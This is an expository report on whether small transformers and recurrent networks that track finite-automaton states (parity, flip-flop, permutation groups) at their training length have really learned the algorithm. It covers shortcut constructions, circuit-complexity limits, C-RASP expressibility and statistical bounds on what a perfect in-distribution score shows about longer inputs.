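# Length-generalization failures on finite automata, and what in-distribution accuracy shows about learned algorithms

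## State tracking and the claim that a network has learned an algorithm

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and input symbol. State tracking is the task of reporting the automaton's state after each symbol of an input sequence, or only after the last. Automata have been linked to neural networks since at least 1956, when Kleene invented regular expressions, a notation for the patterns an automaton can recognise, to analyse the neural networks of his day (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*).

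Researchers now train small networks on automata because the right answer is known for every input at every length. Similar demands arise in practice. A language model that produces JSON must keep its brackets matched, and a software agent must keep track of what its earlier actions have changed. *LEAPS* (2026), a test suite for language models, includes the fairground game in which cups with balls under them change places.

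Small transformers, networks of the type behind most current language models, can track an automaton's state almost without error on new inputs of the length they were trained on, but then fail on longer ones. Someone who has tested such a network only at the training length might say that it has learned the algorithm, a claim that can mean several different things.

### Automata and three examples

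An automaton consists of a set of states Q, a set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ. From a starting state q₀, each symbol σ_t changes the state according to

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls this object a semiautomaton, because a full automaton also attaches an output to each state. The difference does not matter for state tracking, so this report uses "automaton" for both. The formula also suggests the intended algorithm, which is to start at q₀ and apply δ once per symbol, in order.

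The simplest interesting case is parity, where the states and the input symbols are both 0 and 1. An input symbol of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 flips it. Starting from state 0, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The state is 1 exactly when the number of 1s read so far is odd, so the order of the symbols doesn't affect the final state.

Order matters for the one-bit memory, or flip-flop. It has two states, A and B, and three input symbols: "write A", "write B" and "keep". Starting from state A, the input "write B, keep, keep, write A, keep" produces the states B, B, B, A, A. The state always matches the most recent write, so a single past symbol determines it, but that symbol may be any distance back.

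The hardest of the three tasks is composing permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of objects. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and each move swaps either the first two places or the last two. The sequence "first two, last two, first two" gives BAC, then BCA, then CBA, so it exchanges the outer objects. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses the same three moves as its worked example. The same moves in a different order, "first two, first two, last two", give ACB. S₃ is the set of all six rearrangements of three objects, together with the rule for combining them.

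S₅ is the corresponding structure for five objects, with 120 rearrangements. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write a permutation as a list of destinations. For example, 42315 sends the first object to place four, the second to place two, and so on, which turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 to the result keeps the first two objects in place and moves the third to place five, the fourth to place three and the fifth to place four, which gives DBAEC. The permutation 32514 has the same effect as applying the two in that order.

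Any permutation breaks down into swaps of two objects, and it is even or odd according to the number of swaps. In the example above, 42315 takes one swap and is odd, while 12534 takes two and is even. The 60 even permutations of five objects form A₅. Unlike S₃, neither A₅ nor S₅ can be assembled from simple counters; in technical terms, they are not solvable. As Li and colleagues explain, a 1986 result by the computer scientist David Barrington makes it possible to translate the simulation of any finite automaton into tracking permutations in S₅.

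*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares the flip-flop to overwriting a program variable with a new value, a counter such as parity to adding a number to a variable, and a permutation to swapping the contents of two variables.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state h, using the formula h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t), where u_t is a numerical code for the symbol σ_t and g is the same trained function at every step. This has the same form as the automaton's update, and Liu and colleagues describe a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states. If g reproduces δ on the codes for the states, the network runs the intended algorithm. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, points out that computing h₃ requires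 h₂, which in turn requires h₁, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, however many processors are available.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which processes all positions of the sequence at once instead of one after another. In the networks discussed here, an operation called attention lets each position gather information only from itself and earlier positions. For position i, attention computes a score for every position j up to i, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the numbers stored at those positions. If the weights are equal, the average amounts to a count, which is useful for parity. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, attention copies the numbers stored there, which is useful for the flip-flop. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately before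 the next layer begins. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, cites as an advantage that a self-attention layer needs a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number that grows with the length of the sequence.

The number of sequential steps in a transformer therefore depends on its number of layers, which the designer fixes before training. Each layer adds parameters and delay, while a longer input does not require more layers. Input lengths now far exceed layer counts. The six open language models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) have between 40 and 88 layers, whereas *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family built for contexts of a million tokens, the word fragments that serve as a language model's symbols. The automaton experiments of Liu and colleagues used networks with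 1 to 16 layers and sequences of 100 symbols.

This has a direct consequence. A transformer could run the intended algorithm in a single pass if it had one layer per symbol, with layer t performing the t-th update. With 16 layers it would be finished after 16 symbols. If such a network nevertheless gives the right state at symbol 100, it must get there by a shortcut, a computation that yields the automaton's states with far fewer sequential steps than there are symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), on the web page that accompanies *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, stress that they intend no reproach by the word: a shortcut in this sense can be exactly correct. (A transformer that writes out intermediate states and reads them back can take one step per symbol after all, but this is a different way of using it.)

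### Two ways to test a trained network

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs, including their lengths. The inputs must be new because a network might otherwise score well by memorizing the training examples. Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million random sequences of 100 symbols. For parity there are 2¹⁰⁰ such sequences, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the network has almost certainly never seen a new random sequence before, and memorization cannot explain a high score. For every finite automaton they tried, including those for A₅ and S₅, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

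Length generalization is correct behaviour on sequences longer than any in training. Failure is a case of capability misgeneralization, in which a skill shown on training-like inputs breaks down on new ones. Researchers have no common threshold for success. Chung and colleagues train on sequences of up to 60 symbols, test at lengths from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, and record the greatest length at which accuracy is at least 90 percent. Li and colleagues train at length 100 and find the length at which accuracy falls below 98 percent. A network can meet one standard and fail the other, so a claim that it "generalizes to length 500" is hard to interpret unless the threshold is stated.

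The same network can score very differently on the two tests. The transformers trained by Liu and colleagues lost accuracy sharply on parity sequences longer than those in training, while an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, made no errors at the same lengths.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The network has learned the algorithm" can mean that the network gives correct outputs on inputs like those it was trained on. In-distribution accuracy measures this *training-length claim* directly, up to sampling error.

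The claim that a network has learned an algorithm can also be an *every-length claim*, meaning that the network gives correct outputs at all lengths up to a stated bound well beyond those used in training. Theorists often leave out the bound. For instance, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* counts a task as solved if a single model computes the correct output for every input. That definition suits a mathematical model of a network, but a physical network has limited memory, numerical precision and running time, so a claim about it needs a bound, such as 64,000 symbols, before anyone can check it.

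The *procedure claim* is that the network's internal computation is the intended algorithm, with one state update per symbol. Outputs alone, however many, do not show how the network produced them. Zhang and Li (2026) open *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* with this difficulty, writing that accuracy alone "does not reveal what a model has learned".

The claim that a network produces the right states at every length is easily confused with the claim that it computes them by the step-by-step update. Yang and colleagues write that tests of length generalization give "an empirical confirmation" that a transformer learns an implementation of the underlying algorithm. If "an implementation" means any computation that produces the right states at every length, the remark is fair within the tested range. If it means the step-by-step update, the conclusion does not follow from the tests, as a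 hypothetical network for parity shows.

Suppose a network adds up the 1s in its input and reports the remainder after division by two. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 3, and the remainders 1, 1, 0, 1 are the correct states. If the network represents every whole number up to a million exactly and computes the remainder exactly, it is right on every sequence of up to a million symbols. Yet it never flips a bit, and none of its answers depends on the previous one. The every-length claim is therefore true of it, with a bound of a million, but the procedure claim is false. The example is a little idealised. Liu and colleagues note that the feed-forward part of an ordinary transformer has to memorise the remainder for each possible total, but that units with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, would make this unnecessary. For example, the function (1 − cos πn)/2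 is 0 for every even total n and 1 for every odd one.

Suppose a recurrent network stores the state as a pointer on a dial, with up for state 0 and down for state 1, and outputs whichever state the pointer is nearer to. An input of 0 leaves the pointer where it is. An input of 1 should turn it by 180 degrees, but because training was imperfect, it turns by 180.5. On sequences of 100 symbols, the accumulated error never exceeds 50 degrees, so the network is right on all 2¹⁰⁰ of them. After 180 1s, the pointer lies exactly between the two states. From the 181st 1, which comes at around symbol 360 in a random sequence, the output is wrong and stays wrong for hundreds of symbols. The error accumulates even though the network updates its state once per symbol, as the intended algorithm requires.

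A rule with an error in it is arguably not the intended rule, so one could tighten the procedure claim to require that the network also correct its errors. The procedure claim would then include much of the every-length claim, and examining how the network updates its state on short inputs would no longer be enough to establish the procedure claim.

Chung and colleagues showed that affine recurrent networks can drift like the dial. In these networks, for a given input symbol, the new hidden state is a linear function of the old one plus a constant. They proved that if such a network preserves the codes for the states exactly, it cannot also shrink errors in the directions that distinguish one state from another. Small errors from imperfect training therefore add up, and tracking breaks down roughly when the spread among hidden states that stand for the same state reaches half the distance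 between the codes for different states. On the dial, the codes are 180 degrees apart, so the answers go wrong at 90 degrees. In their experiments, most affine networks fell below 90 percent accuracy before length 1,000 on at least some tasks, though a few reached that length. Two types of network with a nonlinear update, which can move a stray hidden state back towards the right code, passed at length 1,000 on all three tasks, which included parity and S₃.

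The last two hypothetical examples are a dial that snaps to exactly up or down after every symbol and a counter whose table of remainders stops at 100.

| Invented network for parity | Right on every input of length 100 | Right up to a million symbols | One state update per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | yes | yes | no |
| Drifting dial | yes | no | yes |
| Dial that snaps back | yes | yes | yes |
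| Counter with a table up to 100 | yes | no | no |

All four would score 100 percent on any test at the training length, so the score alone does not prove either of the stronger claims. It could still be good evidence for one of them if training tends to produce some of these computations and seldom the others. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a trained transformer which agrees exactly with its target on all strings up to a certain length also agrees with it on longer strings. An ordinary test does not establish such agreement, because it covers only a tiny sample of the strings at one length, and that length may be too short. The question is therefore which of the three claims a perfect in-distribution score supports, and what other evidence the rest would need.

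## Shortcut computations that are exact at one length

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with far fewer layers than the input has symbols can correctly compute an automaton's state after every symbol, and they give weights that do this. Each set of weights works on every input, but only up to a length fixed in advance. The proofs do not show that training would find such weights.

### What counts as a shortcut

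A network simulates an automaton at length T if it outputs the correct states q₁, …, q_T for every input sequence of T symbols. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks f₁, f₂, f₃, … in which f_T simulates the automaton at length T and the number of layers grows more slowly than T.

This definition alone admits some uninteresting networks, so Liu and colleagues look for shortcuts whose width, the number of units working side by side in a layer, grows at most polynomially with T and with the numbers of states and symbols. Without that limit, a network with a few layers could store the answer to every possible input, which for parity at length 100 would take 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Ten layers could instead handle ten symbols each, and each layer would have to recognise only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different blocks. At length 10,000, however, the same plan takes 100 layers that each recognise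 2¹⁰⁰ blocks.

### Composing transition functions in pairs

Each input symbol σ defines a function δ(·, σ) that maps each state to the next one. Reading several symbols composes their functions. Composition is associative, so the functions can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. A network can therefore combine the functions for symbols 5 and 6 without first computing the state after symbol 4.

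In the fairground game with three cups and one ball, the state is the ball's place (1, 2 or 3). The symbol F swaps the cups in the first two places, and L swaps the last two. Each function can be written as three numbers, which give the ball's new place if it was at place 1, 2 or 3, in that order. F is then 213 and L is 132. Suppose the ball starts at place 1 and the input is F, L, F, L, F, F, L, F.

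| Layer | Functions at the end of the layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | symbols 1–2: 312; symbols 3–4: 312; symbols 5–6: 123; symbols 7–8: 231 |
| 2 | symbols 1–4: 231; symbols 5–8: 231 |
| 3 | symbols 1–8: 312 |

The last list begins with 3, so a ball that started at place 1 is now at place 3. Following the ball swap by swap gives the places 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3. The final answer is the same, but this method takes eight steps instead of three.

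The network must compute the state after every symbol, not only the last, so all positions do this work at once. In layer 1, each position combines its own function with the one stored one place back. In layer 2 it looks two places back, in layer 3 four places back, and so on. Extra positions before the start hold a function that sends every state to the starting state, so looking back past the start still gives the correct state. One attention head copies a position's own function, a second head copies the earlier one, and the feed-forward network composes the two. Liu and colleagues represent positions as evenly spaced points on a circle, so the second head can look back a set distance by rotating through a fixed angle.

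The feed-forward network depends only on the number of states, but the number of layers is log₂ T, rounded up, which gives 3 layers for 8 symbols and 7 for 100. As T grows, the points on the circle also move closer together, and the attention weights must grow to separate neighbouring points. Suppose a ninth symbol, L, follows the eight above and moves the ball from place 3 to place 2. Even if the position codes still worked, the three-layer network would combine only symbols 2 to 9, omitting the first swap, and would put the ball at place 1.

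Combining k functions at a time instead of two reduces the number of layers to about log_k T, but the width needed grows exponentially with k, as Liu and colleagues point out on their web page. With k = T, one layer would be enough, but it would be prohibitively wide.

### Counting the 1s and looking up the remainder

For parity, a single layer can count the 1s and look up the remainder.

Uniform attention produces an average rather than a count. An average of one half could mean one 1 among two symbols or two 1s among four, which have different correct answers. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding a position at the start that stores the value zero. At position t, this extra position receives (2T − t)/(2T) of the attention, leaving 1/(2T) for each of the t real symbols. The result is the number of 1s so far divided by 2T, whatever the value of t. With T = 4, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives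 1/8, 1/8, 2/8, 3/8.

The feed-forward network then works as a lookup table. For each value that can occur, four units together produce a bump, an output that is positive near that value and zero elsewhere. Keeping only the bumps for odd counts gives the states 1, 1, 0, 1. For a counter modulo n and inputs of length T, the construction uses 4nT units, or 800 for parity at length 100.

The size of this table, the scale 1/2T and the extra position all depend on T. Above the largest count in the table, every bump is zero, so the network outputs state 0 for both 101 and 102 ones. The attention score of the extra position is log(2T − t), which is undefined at position 2T. Periodic units would replace only the table, so the scale and the extra position would still depend on T.

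### Splitting an automaton into counters and memories

Liu and colleagues explain their third construction with the example of a car on a circular road that has four stations. The symbol D drives the car to the next station, and U turns it around on the spot. Four stations and two directions give eight states. The order of the symbols matters because driving and then turning leaves the car in a different state from turning and then driving.

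Suppose the car starts at station 0 and the input is D, D, D, U, D, D, U, U, D. The direction depends only on whether the number of Us so far is odd or even, so a parity counter finds the direction at every position at once. Each D then gets a plus sign if the car faces forwards and a minus sign if it faces backwards. The signed sum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and its remainder after division by four is the final station, 0. This replaces a problem in which order matters with two counting problems, one after the other. Tracking all six rearrangements of three objects is the same problem with three stations.

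Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton splits into simple parts in this way. The parts form a cascade, in which each part reads the input symbol and the states of the parts before it. An automaton is solvable if it can be built from only memories and counters modulo prime numbers. The theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it.

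The memories are versions of the flip-flop, possibly with more than two states, and each takes one layer. Attention must find the most recent write. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, a write at position j gets the score c·j/T and a "keep" at position j gets c·(j/T − 1), for a large number c. Up to position T, no "keep" scores above zero, so the latest write has the highest score. Two neighbouring writes differ in score by only c/T, so c must grow somewhat faster than T for nearly all the attention to fall on the later one.

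Each counter and memory takes a fixed number of layers, and the number of these parts depends only on the automaton, so a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a number of layers that does not grow with T. The depth is at most of order |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states, but the width can grow far faster than exponentially with |Q|.

The network still depends on T even when its depth is constant, because the counters' remainder tables grow in proportion to T and the memories divide positions by T. For example, a memory built for T = 100 can fail on a longer input whose last write is at position 40. A "keep" at position 150 scores 0.5c, more than the write's 0.4c, so attention falls on the "keep". The construction stores the starting state with that symbol, so the network outputs the starting state whatever the write was.

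Some automata have even shallower solutions. One example is a corridor of n cells in which each symbol moves a walker one step left or right, and a step into a wall has no effect. From the leftmost cell, "left, left, right, right" ends in the third cell, while "left, right, left, right" ends in the second, so adding up the steps is not enough. A network can instead find the last time the walker was in an end cell and add up the steps since then. Liu and colleagues show that two layers suffice for any n and T, although the width still grows with T and the network needs a max-pooling operation that standard transformers lack.

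### One network per length

Each of these constructions produces a different network for each T. The values below come from Liu and colleagues' formulas, with a two-state automaton for the memory.

| Part of the network | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers for pairwise composition | 7 | 10 |
| Feed-forward units for parity | 800 | 8,000 |
| Multiplier c for the memory | about 810 | about 10,400 |

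The theorems therefore establish that for every length there is a network that is correct at that length. Training produces a single network, however, and the theorems do not show that any one network works beyond the length it was constructed for, let alone at every length.

Networks in the same family also produce the same outputs on short inputs. The network for 1,000 symbols outputs the state after each symbol, so it is also correct on inputs of 100 symbols. A test at length 100 therefore gives the same result for this network and the one for 100 symbols.

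The counter in this construction needs a table of size T, but not every counter does. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that one fixed eight-layer network can count modulo any given prime at all lengths. The proof idealises the network by assuming that attention averages exactly over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, and that the number of bits in each number grows with the logarithm of the input length. A physical network has a fixed number of bits, so the result is a reason not to dismiss the claim that a network computes parity at every length, but it isn't evidence that a particular trained network does.

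### A limit for A₅ and S₅

A₅ and S₅ are not solvable, so the decomposition into counters and memories does not cover them. Pairwise composition still does, but with a number of layers that grows with T. Liu and colleagues show that there is probably no way around this. For any automaton that is not solvable, once T is large enough, no transformer can simulate it at length T if

- its depth does not depend on T,
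- its width grows at most polynomially with T, and
- its numbers have a precision of order log T bits,

unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

TC⁰ and NC¹ are classes of problems that circuits of logic gates can solve. In TC⁰, the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, the number of gates grows polynomially, and a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does in pairwise composition. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and most theorists expect it to be larger, but nobody has proved it.

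The limit follows because a transformer that satisfies the three conditions can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. Barrington's 1986 result implies that tracking permutations in A₅ or S₅ is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If such a constant-depth transformer could track S₅ at all lengths, every NC¹ problem would therefore be in TC⁰.

A trained transformer has fixed depth, width and precision, so it cannot track S₅ at every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹. This is a reason to doubt any claim that it does, even before testing and however high its accuracy at length 100.

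The result is much weaker against a claim that covers only inputs up to a stated length. It does not give the length at which errors must begin, and it guarantees only that some input produces an error. Pairwise composition with 16 layers, the depth of the largest networks that Liu and colleagues trained, is exact up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 symbols. The theorem is therefore compatible with a claim that a 16-layer transformer tracks S₅ up to 64,000 symbols. Only evidence about that network can settle the claim.

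### Which automata transformers extend to longer inputs

Constant-depth transformers can simulate solvable automata and probably cannot simulate the rest, but solvability is a poor predictor of length generalization. Transformers have trouble generalizing to longer inputs on both parity and the flip-flop, which are the basic units of the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. Expressibility in C-RASP, a small programming language for counting, is a better predictor.

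A C-RASP program is a fixed list of yes-or-no conditions evaluated at every position of the input. The simplest conditions concern the symbol at that position. Others combine earlier conditions with "and" and "not". The rest count the positions so far that satisfy earlier conditions, add or subtract these counts with whole-number coefficients, and compare the result with a constant, as in "there have been more a's than b's so far". The same program must work at all lengths, so its constants cannot depend on T.

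Yang and colleagues worked out which finite automata C-RASP can track. Their criterion concerns groups of states that an automaton can keep returning to. For any two states in such a group, the program needs a count that differs between them and stays within fixed bounds however long the automaton moves around in the group. An unbounded count fails because a long enough input pushes it past every constant in the program, after which each comparison always gives the same answer. A bounded count must have the same value whenever the automaton returns to the same state, because otherwise repeating the loop would push it past any bound.

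Parity fails this test because reading 1 twice returns the automaton to its starting state. Two 1s must therefore leave the count unchanged, which means each 1 must too, so no bounded count can distinguish the two states. The flip-flop also fails, because the symbol "write A" leads to state A from either state and changes the count by the same amount each time. If the count always has the same value in state A, it must have had the same value in both states before the write.

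#### The two languages (ab+bbaa)* and (ab+aabb)*

The language (ab+bbaa)* consists of all strings made by joining blocks of ab and bbaa, and (ab+aabb)* is the same with aabb in place of bbaa. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on both languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. The networks generalized to longer strings of the first language but not of the second. Krohn–Rhodes theory gives no reason to expect this difference, since neither language's automaton contains a modular counter.

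A natural count for both is the number of a's minus the number of b's, which returns to zero at the end of each block. This almost suffices for the first language, but the difference is −1 both after the first b of bbaa, where the next symbol must be b, and after bba, where it must be a. A second count can separate these states by adding one wherever the difference is −2 and subtracting one wherever an a brings the difference back to zero. The two counts on the string abbbaa are as follows.

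| Symbol | a | b | b | b | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of a's minus number of b's | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference is the same after the third and fifth symbols, but the second count differs. Both counts stay bounded on all valid strings, and together they also detect the first invalid symbol, so (ab+bbaa)* is in C-RASP.

In the second language, the difference is 1 after `a` and after `aab`. The two states differ because another `a` may follow the first but not the second. However, reading `b` completes the block in both cases and so leads to the same state. By the same argument as for "write A", every bounded count must have the same value in both states, and further counting cannot separate them. The language `(ab+aabb)*` is therefore not in C-RASP.

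In Yang and colleagues' algebraic terms, this obstacle arises when an automaton has two different operations, repeating either one has the same effect as doing it once, and further symbols can turn each into the other. "Write A" and "write B" are such a pair. An automaton can avoid this obstacle and still lie outside C-RASP. In (ab+bba)*, a simple count must return to its old value after both ab and bba. Since bba has one more b than ab, b must add nothing to the count, and then a must add nothing either, which leaves no useful bounded count to start from.

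The full decision procedure searches for bounded counts, uses them to form new conditions, counts over those conditions, and stops when it has separated all the states or can make no further progress. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the algebraic structure that describes the language.

#### Representation and training

C-RASP describes what a certain kind of transformer can represent. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* collects results showing that numerical precision strongly affects how much a single network can represent at all lengths.

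| Precision | Automata that one transformer can track at every length |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits | those that never return to a state once they have left it |
| Fixed number of bits, except in the attention averages | those in C-RASP |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length, with idealised attention | the solvable ones, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

The row for a fixed number of bits depends on details of the arithmetic, such as the order in which the network adds numbers, and some versions of the arithmetic allow a few more automata. No version allows a transformer with fixed precision to track parity at all lengths. Without a bound on length, the every-length claim about parity is therefore false for such a transformer, and this time the conclusion requires no assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹.

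Even when a program that extends to longer strings exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that an idealised form of training achieves length generalization on every language in C-RASP. The evidence for ordinary training is experimental. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. They kept only runs that scored 100 percent on new strings of lengths seen in training. On languages in C-RASP, the best runs stayed almost perfect well beyond the training range. On the others, accuracy dropped soon after length 50. Using ten times as much training data did not change this pattern.

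The results for each language come from the network design that did best on the longest strings. This makes the failures outside C-RASP more convincing, because even the best design did not generalize to longer strings. It makes the successes less convincing, although averages over five successful runs per language showed the same division between languages inside and outside C-RASP. The networks had no positional encodings, and a separator followed each symbol so that the network could not read the state off the last symbol. With positional encodings, networks generalize on a different set of languages, and there is not yet a procedure for deciding which languages belong to it.

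Other experiments give less support to C-RASP as a predictor. Li and Cotterell concluded in 2025 that transformers fail on all automata that can return to a state they have left, a group that includes much of C-RASP. Yang and colleagues reply that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages from the disputed part and trained networks to classify whole strings instead of predicting step by step. That reply does not cover the transformers in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. In tests with up to 64,000 state changes, they failed to generalize to longer inputs even on automata that never return to a state they have left, all of which are in C-RASP. Knowing that an automaton is in C-RASP is thus good evidence that a transformer can generalize to several times its training length under the conditions that Yang and colleagues chose, but much weaker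 evidence for lengths in the tens of thousands.

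## What a perfect score at familiar lengths establishes

Suppose a network gives the right final state on 1,000 new random sequences of the training length. If its true error rate were ε, the probability of getting all 1,000 right would be (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5 percent for ε = 0.003, so a network with a higher error rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty. In general, (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 when ε ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n tests without an error, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 3/n.

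The n tests must be independent. A network that reports the state after each of 100 symbols gives 100,000 answers on 1,000 sequences, but the answers within a sequence depend on one another, so n is still 1,000. If only the best of 20 trained networks is reported, a perfect score had 20 chances to occur by luck, and the bound rises to about 6/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 × 20 is about 6. The bound returns to 3/n if the chosen network also makes no errors on n new sequences.

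With these precautions, a perfect score supports the training-length claim. There are too many possible sequences for the model to have memorized whole ones. Memorization could help only with the first few answers, because a million random sequences contain about 61 percent of all possible 20-symbol openings but less than 0.1 percent of 30-symbol ones.

A network that gives the correct state after 100 symbols must have learned some regularity, but not necessarily the automaton's rule. In parity, the final state depends only on the number of 1s, which has just 101 possible values at this length, so a network can memorize an answer for each value.

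### A remainder table that stops at 75

Consider a network that counts the 1s and looks up the remainder, but whose table ends at 75. For any higher count it outputs state 0. On a random sequence of 100 symbols, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the final count exceeds 75 with probability

[C(100, 76) + C(100, 77) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰,

where C(100, k) is the number of sequences with exactly k 1s. The first term is 7.98 × 10²², the second is 2.49 × 10²², and the whole sum is 1.147 × 10²³. Dividing by 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.268 × 10³⁰ gives 9.05 × 10⁻⁸, or about one sequence in 11 million. The network errs even less often than this, because state 0 is correct for even counts. Only the odd counts from 77 upwards lead to a wrong final state, and their total probability is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸.

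A tester would need about 140 million random sequences for a 95 percent chance of seeing one wrong final state. Training is also unlikely to cover these cases. Among a million training sequences, the expected number with more than 75 1s is 0.09, so about 91 percent of training sets of that size contain none. Liu and colleagues expect their own networks to make this kind of mistake, even at the training length, if training never included outlying counts.

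At length 200, the average number of ones is 100. The probability of at most 75 ones is the sum of C(200, k) for k from 0 to 75, divided by 2²⁰⁰, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The other 99.975 percent of sequences contain more ones than the table covers.

| Length | Random sequences with more than 75 1s |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000009% |
| 120 | 0.22% |
| 150 | 46.7% |
| 200 | 99.975% |

At length 100, the network would pass any test a researcher is likely to run, but at length 200 its final answer is almost always "state 0", which is right only half the time.

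### From one distribution to another

An error rate measured on one distribution sometimes carries over to another. Let P be the distribution of the test sequences and Q a new one, and suppose that no sequence is more than B times as probable under Q as under P. If E is the set of sequences on which the network errs, then

Q(E) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ B · P(x) = B · P(E),

where both sums run over the sequences x in E. The error rate under Q is thus at most B times the error rate under P.

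This bound is useful when the distribution changes only slightly. Suppose the share of 1s in parity sequences of length 100 rises from 50 to 52 percent. The probability ratio is largest for the sequence of one hundred 1s, where it is (0.52/0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50. A million tests without an error under the old distribution put the error rate below 0.0003 percent. Multiplying by 50 puts the error rate under the new distribution below about 0.015 percent.

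The inequality gives no useful limit on the error rate for longer sequences. If every test sequence has 100 symbols, a sequence of 101 symbols has probability zero under P, and no finite B makes B × 0 as large as its probability under Q. When only a share α of the new sequences are longer, the error rate is at most α + B · P(E), with B calculated from the sequences of the old length. When all of them are longer, α is 1, and the bound is 100 percent. Any useful limit on the error rate at new lengths therefore requires knowledge about the network or its training, in addition to the score.

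### Sparse flip-flop strings

Even at equal length, B can be so large that the inequality is useless. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained transformers on the one-bit memory. Each string had 512 symbols, or 256 pairs of an instruction and a bit. The instructions were "write", "read" and "ignore", and the bit after a "read" had to match the bit after the most recent "write". For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the correct next symbol is 0.

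The first instruction was always "write" and the last always "read", which left 254 free instructions. In training, each of these was "ignore" with probability 0.8 and "write" or "read" with probability 0.1 each. One of the tests used probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 instead.

An "ignore" is 0.98/0.8 = 1.225 times as probable in the new strings, while a "write" or "read" is only a tenth as probable. The ratio is therefore largest when all 254 free instructions are "ignore", and

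B = 1.225²⁵⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²².

Strings of this kind make up 0.98²⁵⁴, or about 0.6 percent, of the new distribution, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵ of the training distribution. Proving by the inequality that a network errs on fewer than 1 percent of the sparse strings would require about 7 × 10²⁴ error-free tests on strings like those in training.

Liu and colleagues had 1,000 such strings, with 26,508 reads. Apart from a few runs in which training had not converged, the final networks made no errors on them. By the 3/n rule, fewer than 0.3 percent of training-like strings should contain an error. (Counting each read as a separate test would give 0.011 percent, but reads in the same string are not independent.)

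On 100,000 sparse strings, the transformers were mostly right but made sporadic errors. The error rate varied a lot between runs that differed only in random seed, and even between stages of the same run. A limit on how far back the networks could look can't fully explain the errors, because they also made errors on dense strings, in which only 10 percent of the free instructions were "ignore" and the latest write was usually close by.

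An LSTM with one layer, trained on a twentieth as many strings, made no errors on these tests in any of 100 runs. It faced the same change of distribution as the transformers, with the same B, so a large B allows errors but does not imply them. The two kinds of network scored equally well on training-like strings. They differed in architecture, and the score contains no information about that. The LSTM's result covers only strings of 512 symbols, and Liu and colleagues allow that recurrent networks may fail when the distance between a write and a read is extremely long.

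They also tried to remove the transformers' errors, training more than 10,000 transformers in all. Some changes to the architecture or training procedure reduced the error rate by orders of magnitude, but none eliminated the errors reliably. The most effective remedy was to train on an equal mixture of three distributions, including the sparse and dense ones. With this mixture, 6 of 25 runs showed no errors. If a third of the training strings come from the sparse distribution, no sparse string is more than three times as probable in the new test as in training, so B in the inequality is at most 3. A perfect score on the mixture would therefore be strong evidence about sparse strings as well.

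### When short strings are enough

If we know how many states a machine has, its outputs on a few short strings can determine its behaviour at every length. In 1956 Edward Moore studied how to tell automata apart by experimenting with their inputs and outputs. Suppose two automata have m and n states, and each state outputs 0 or 1. If the automata ever give different outputs, they do so on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols.

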